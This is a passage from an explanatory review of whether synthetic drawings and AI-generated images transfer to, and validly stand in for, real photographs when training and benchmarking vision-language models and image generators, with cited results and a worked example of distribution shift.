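Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, tested whether training on made scenes improves a model's answers about photographs, which would show that the two have something in common. They trained five models on 1,296 drawings of single shapes, made with their CIVET program, and then tested them on other drawings and on 8,548 questions about photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. The models had to say which of nine regions of the picture, such as "top left", contained an object, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

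| Model | Drawings before | Drawings after | Photographs before | Photographs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42% | 100% | 30% | 43% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67% | 100% | 45% | 65% |
| Molmo | 62% | 96% | 37% | 58% |
| Qwen2-VL | 61% | 99% | 39% | 60% |
| CLIP | 12% | 100% | 22% | 22% |

Four of the five models improved on photographs by 13 to 21 points, a large gain for so little training. Training on the drawings worked about as well as training on a balanced set of 1,296 COCO questions for LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, worse for LLaVA-NeXT and CLIP, and better for Molmo. Rizzoli and colleagues emphasise that the drawings worked better than the full set of about 161,000 COCO training questions, but that comparison is less fair because training on the full set broke some of the models. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, gave only empty replies afterwards.

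The same table is strong evidence that success on drawings doesn't carry over to photographs. After training, all five models were nearly perfect on drawings, but their scores on photographs ranged from 22% to 65%. CLIP learned the drawings completely and gained nothing on photographs. Some questions about the photographs may have no clear answer, since a large object can spread across several regions, but this can't explain why models with almost the same score on drawings scored so differently on photographs.

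Even if training on made scenes improves a particular model, made scenes are a valid test only if scores on them predict which models will do well on photographs. In another experiment in the same study, Rizzoli and colleagues added three other objects to each training drawing. LLaVA-NeXT still scored 100% on the plain drawings, and its score on photographs rose to 54%. With five added objects, its score on the plain drawings fell to 81%, but it still scored 48% on photographs. Ranking the three versions by their scores on drawings would put this one last, although it did better on photographs than the version trained without added objects, which scored 100% on drawings.

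Training on AI-generated pictures has also helped with photographs. Zhou and colleagues trained three VLMs on 10,000 pictures from their VisionFoundry pipeline, and all three improved on every visual perception benchmark tested. The gains varied widely. On the 3D part of CV-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 66.0% to 76.5%, while Llama 3.2 11B rose only from 74.4% to 75.3%. On RealWorldQA, which has questions about real scenes, the three models gained 1.6 to 1.9 points.

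Part of such a gain may come from learning how to answer. One of the models, MiMo-VL-7B, rose from 50.5% to 81.6% on MMBench, a broad benchmark that the training didn't target. A jump that large seems more likely to come from learning the expected answer format than from much better visual perception. Repeating the training with the pictures blacked out, as in the physics experiment described earlier, would show how much of each gain depends on the pictures.

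*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* reports a similar transfer for models that draw pictures. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw coloured shapes, using a program that rewarded it for each requirement in the prompt it met. Its score on GenEval, which uses prompts about everyday objects, rose from 0.616 to 0.729, mostly because it got better at positions and counts. For 160 ordinary prompts, people preferred its pictures to the original model's 71.6% of the time.

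The trained model also got better at drawing written text, from 0.476 to 0.587, although the shapes contain no text. It had presumably learned something general, such as following a prompt more closely. So the improvement on ordinary prompts can't show that a shape-drawing test measures the specific skills those prompts need.

### Looking real and being typical

Image generators can now make pictures that people struggle to tell from photographs. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), people judged whether pictures from a deliberately difficult set of 120 were real or generated. They were right only 54% of the time, where guessing gives about 50%. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues found a success rate of 62% across about 287,000 judgements in a larger online quiz (*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*).

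People in these studies judge one picture at a time, so their judgments don't show that a benchmark made from such pictures is as good as one made from photographs. Each picture can look real even when the collection is unlike any collection of photographs. For example, a generator might make a thousand convincing kitchens that are all tidy and well lit, with the apples in the middle of the table.

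Suppose a model counts apples correctly in 95% of pictures where every apple is fully visible and 50% of those where some are partly hidden. If 90% of the generated pictures have no hidden apples, it scores:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

If only 40% of ordinary photographs have no hidden apples, it scores:

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%

The model is equally good at both kinds of picture, and nobody could tell a single generated picture from a photograph, but the scores are 22.5 points apart. The builder can correct for this by checking how often apples are hidden in a sample of photographs and weighting the results to match. This works only for differences the builder has thought of and can measure.

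Three sets of pictures can show whether a gap comes from how the pictures look or from what they contain. The builder sets out 100 tables of real and wax apples and photographs them. The renderer then draws the same 100 tables from their lists of objects. Finally, the builder collects 100 ordinary photographs that happen to include imitation fruit, perhaps in shop displays and kitchens, and has several people label them. The results might look like these invented ones.

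| Pictures | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered tables | 90% | 97% |
| Photographs of the same tables | 86% | 96% |
| Ordinary photographs | 61% | 88% |

The first two sets have the same contents, so the 4-point difference between them would come from either how the pictures look or chance, and 100 pictures are too few to tell which. The 25-point drop between the staged and ordinary photographs is too large to be luck. More realistic rendering wouldn't reduce it, because both sets are already photographs. People's scores also drop by 8 points, which suggests some of the ordinary photographs are unclear or wrongly labelled. The rest of the drop probably comes from things the staged tables lack, such as fruit piled in bowls or wax apples with no visible seam.

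Benchmarks built from real pictures or footage, such as *Humanity's Sixth Sense* and VSI-SUPER-WILD, avoid this gap, but their builders can't control each object as they could in a renderer. In the apple example, the builder could look through the ordinary photographs that the model got wrong, find what they have in common, and add it to the renderer's settings. If the model then also fails on rendered bowls of piled fruit, the builder can vary the height of the pile, the lighting and the number of wax apples separately to find which causes the errors.
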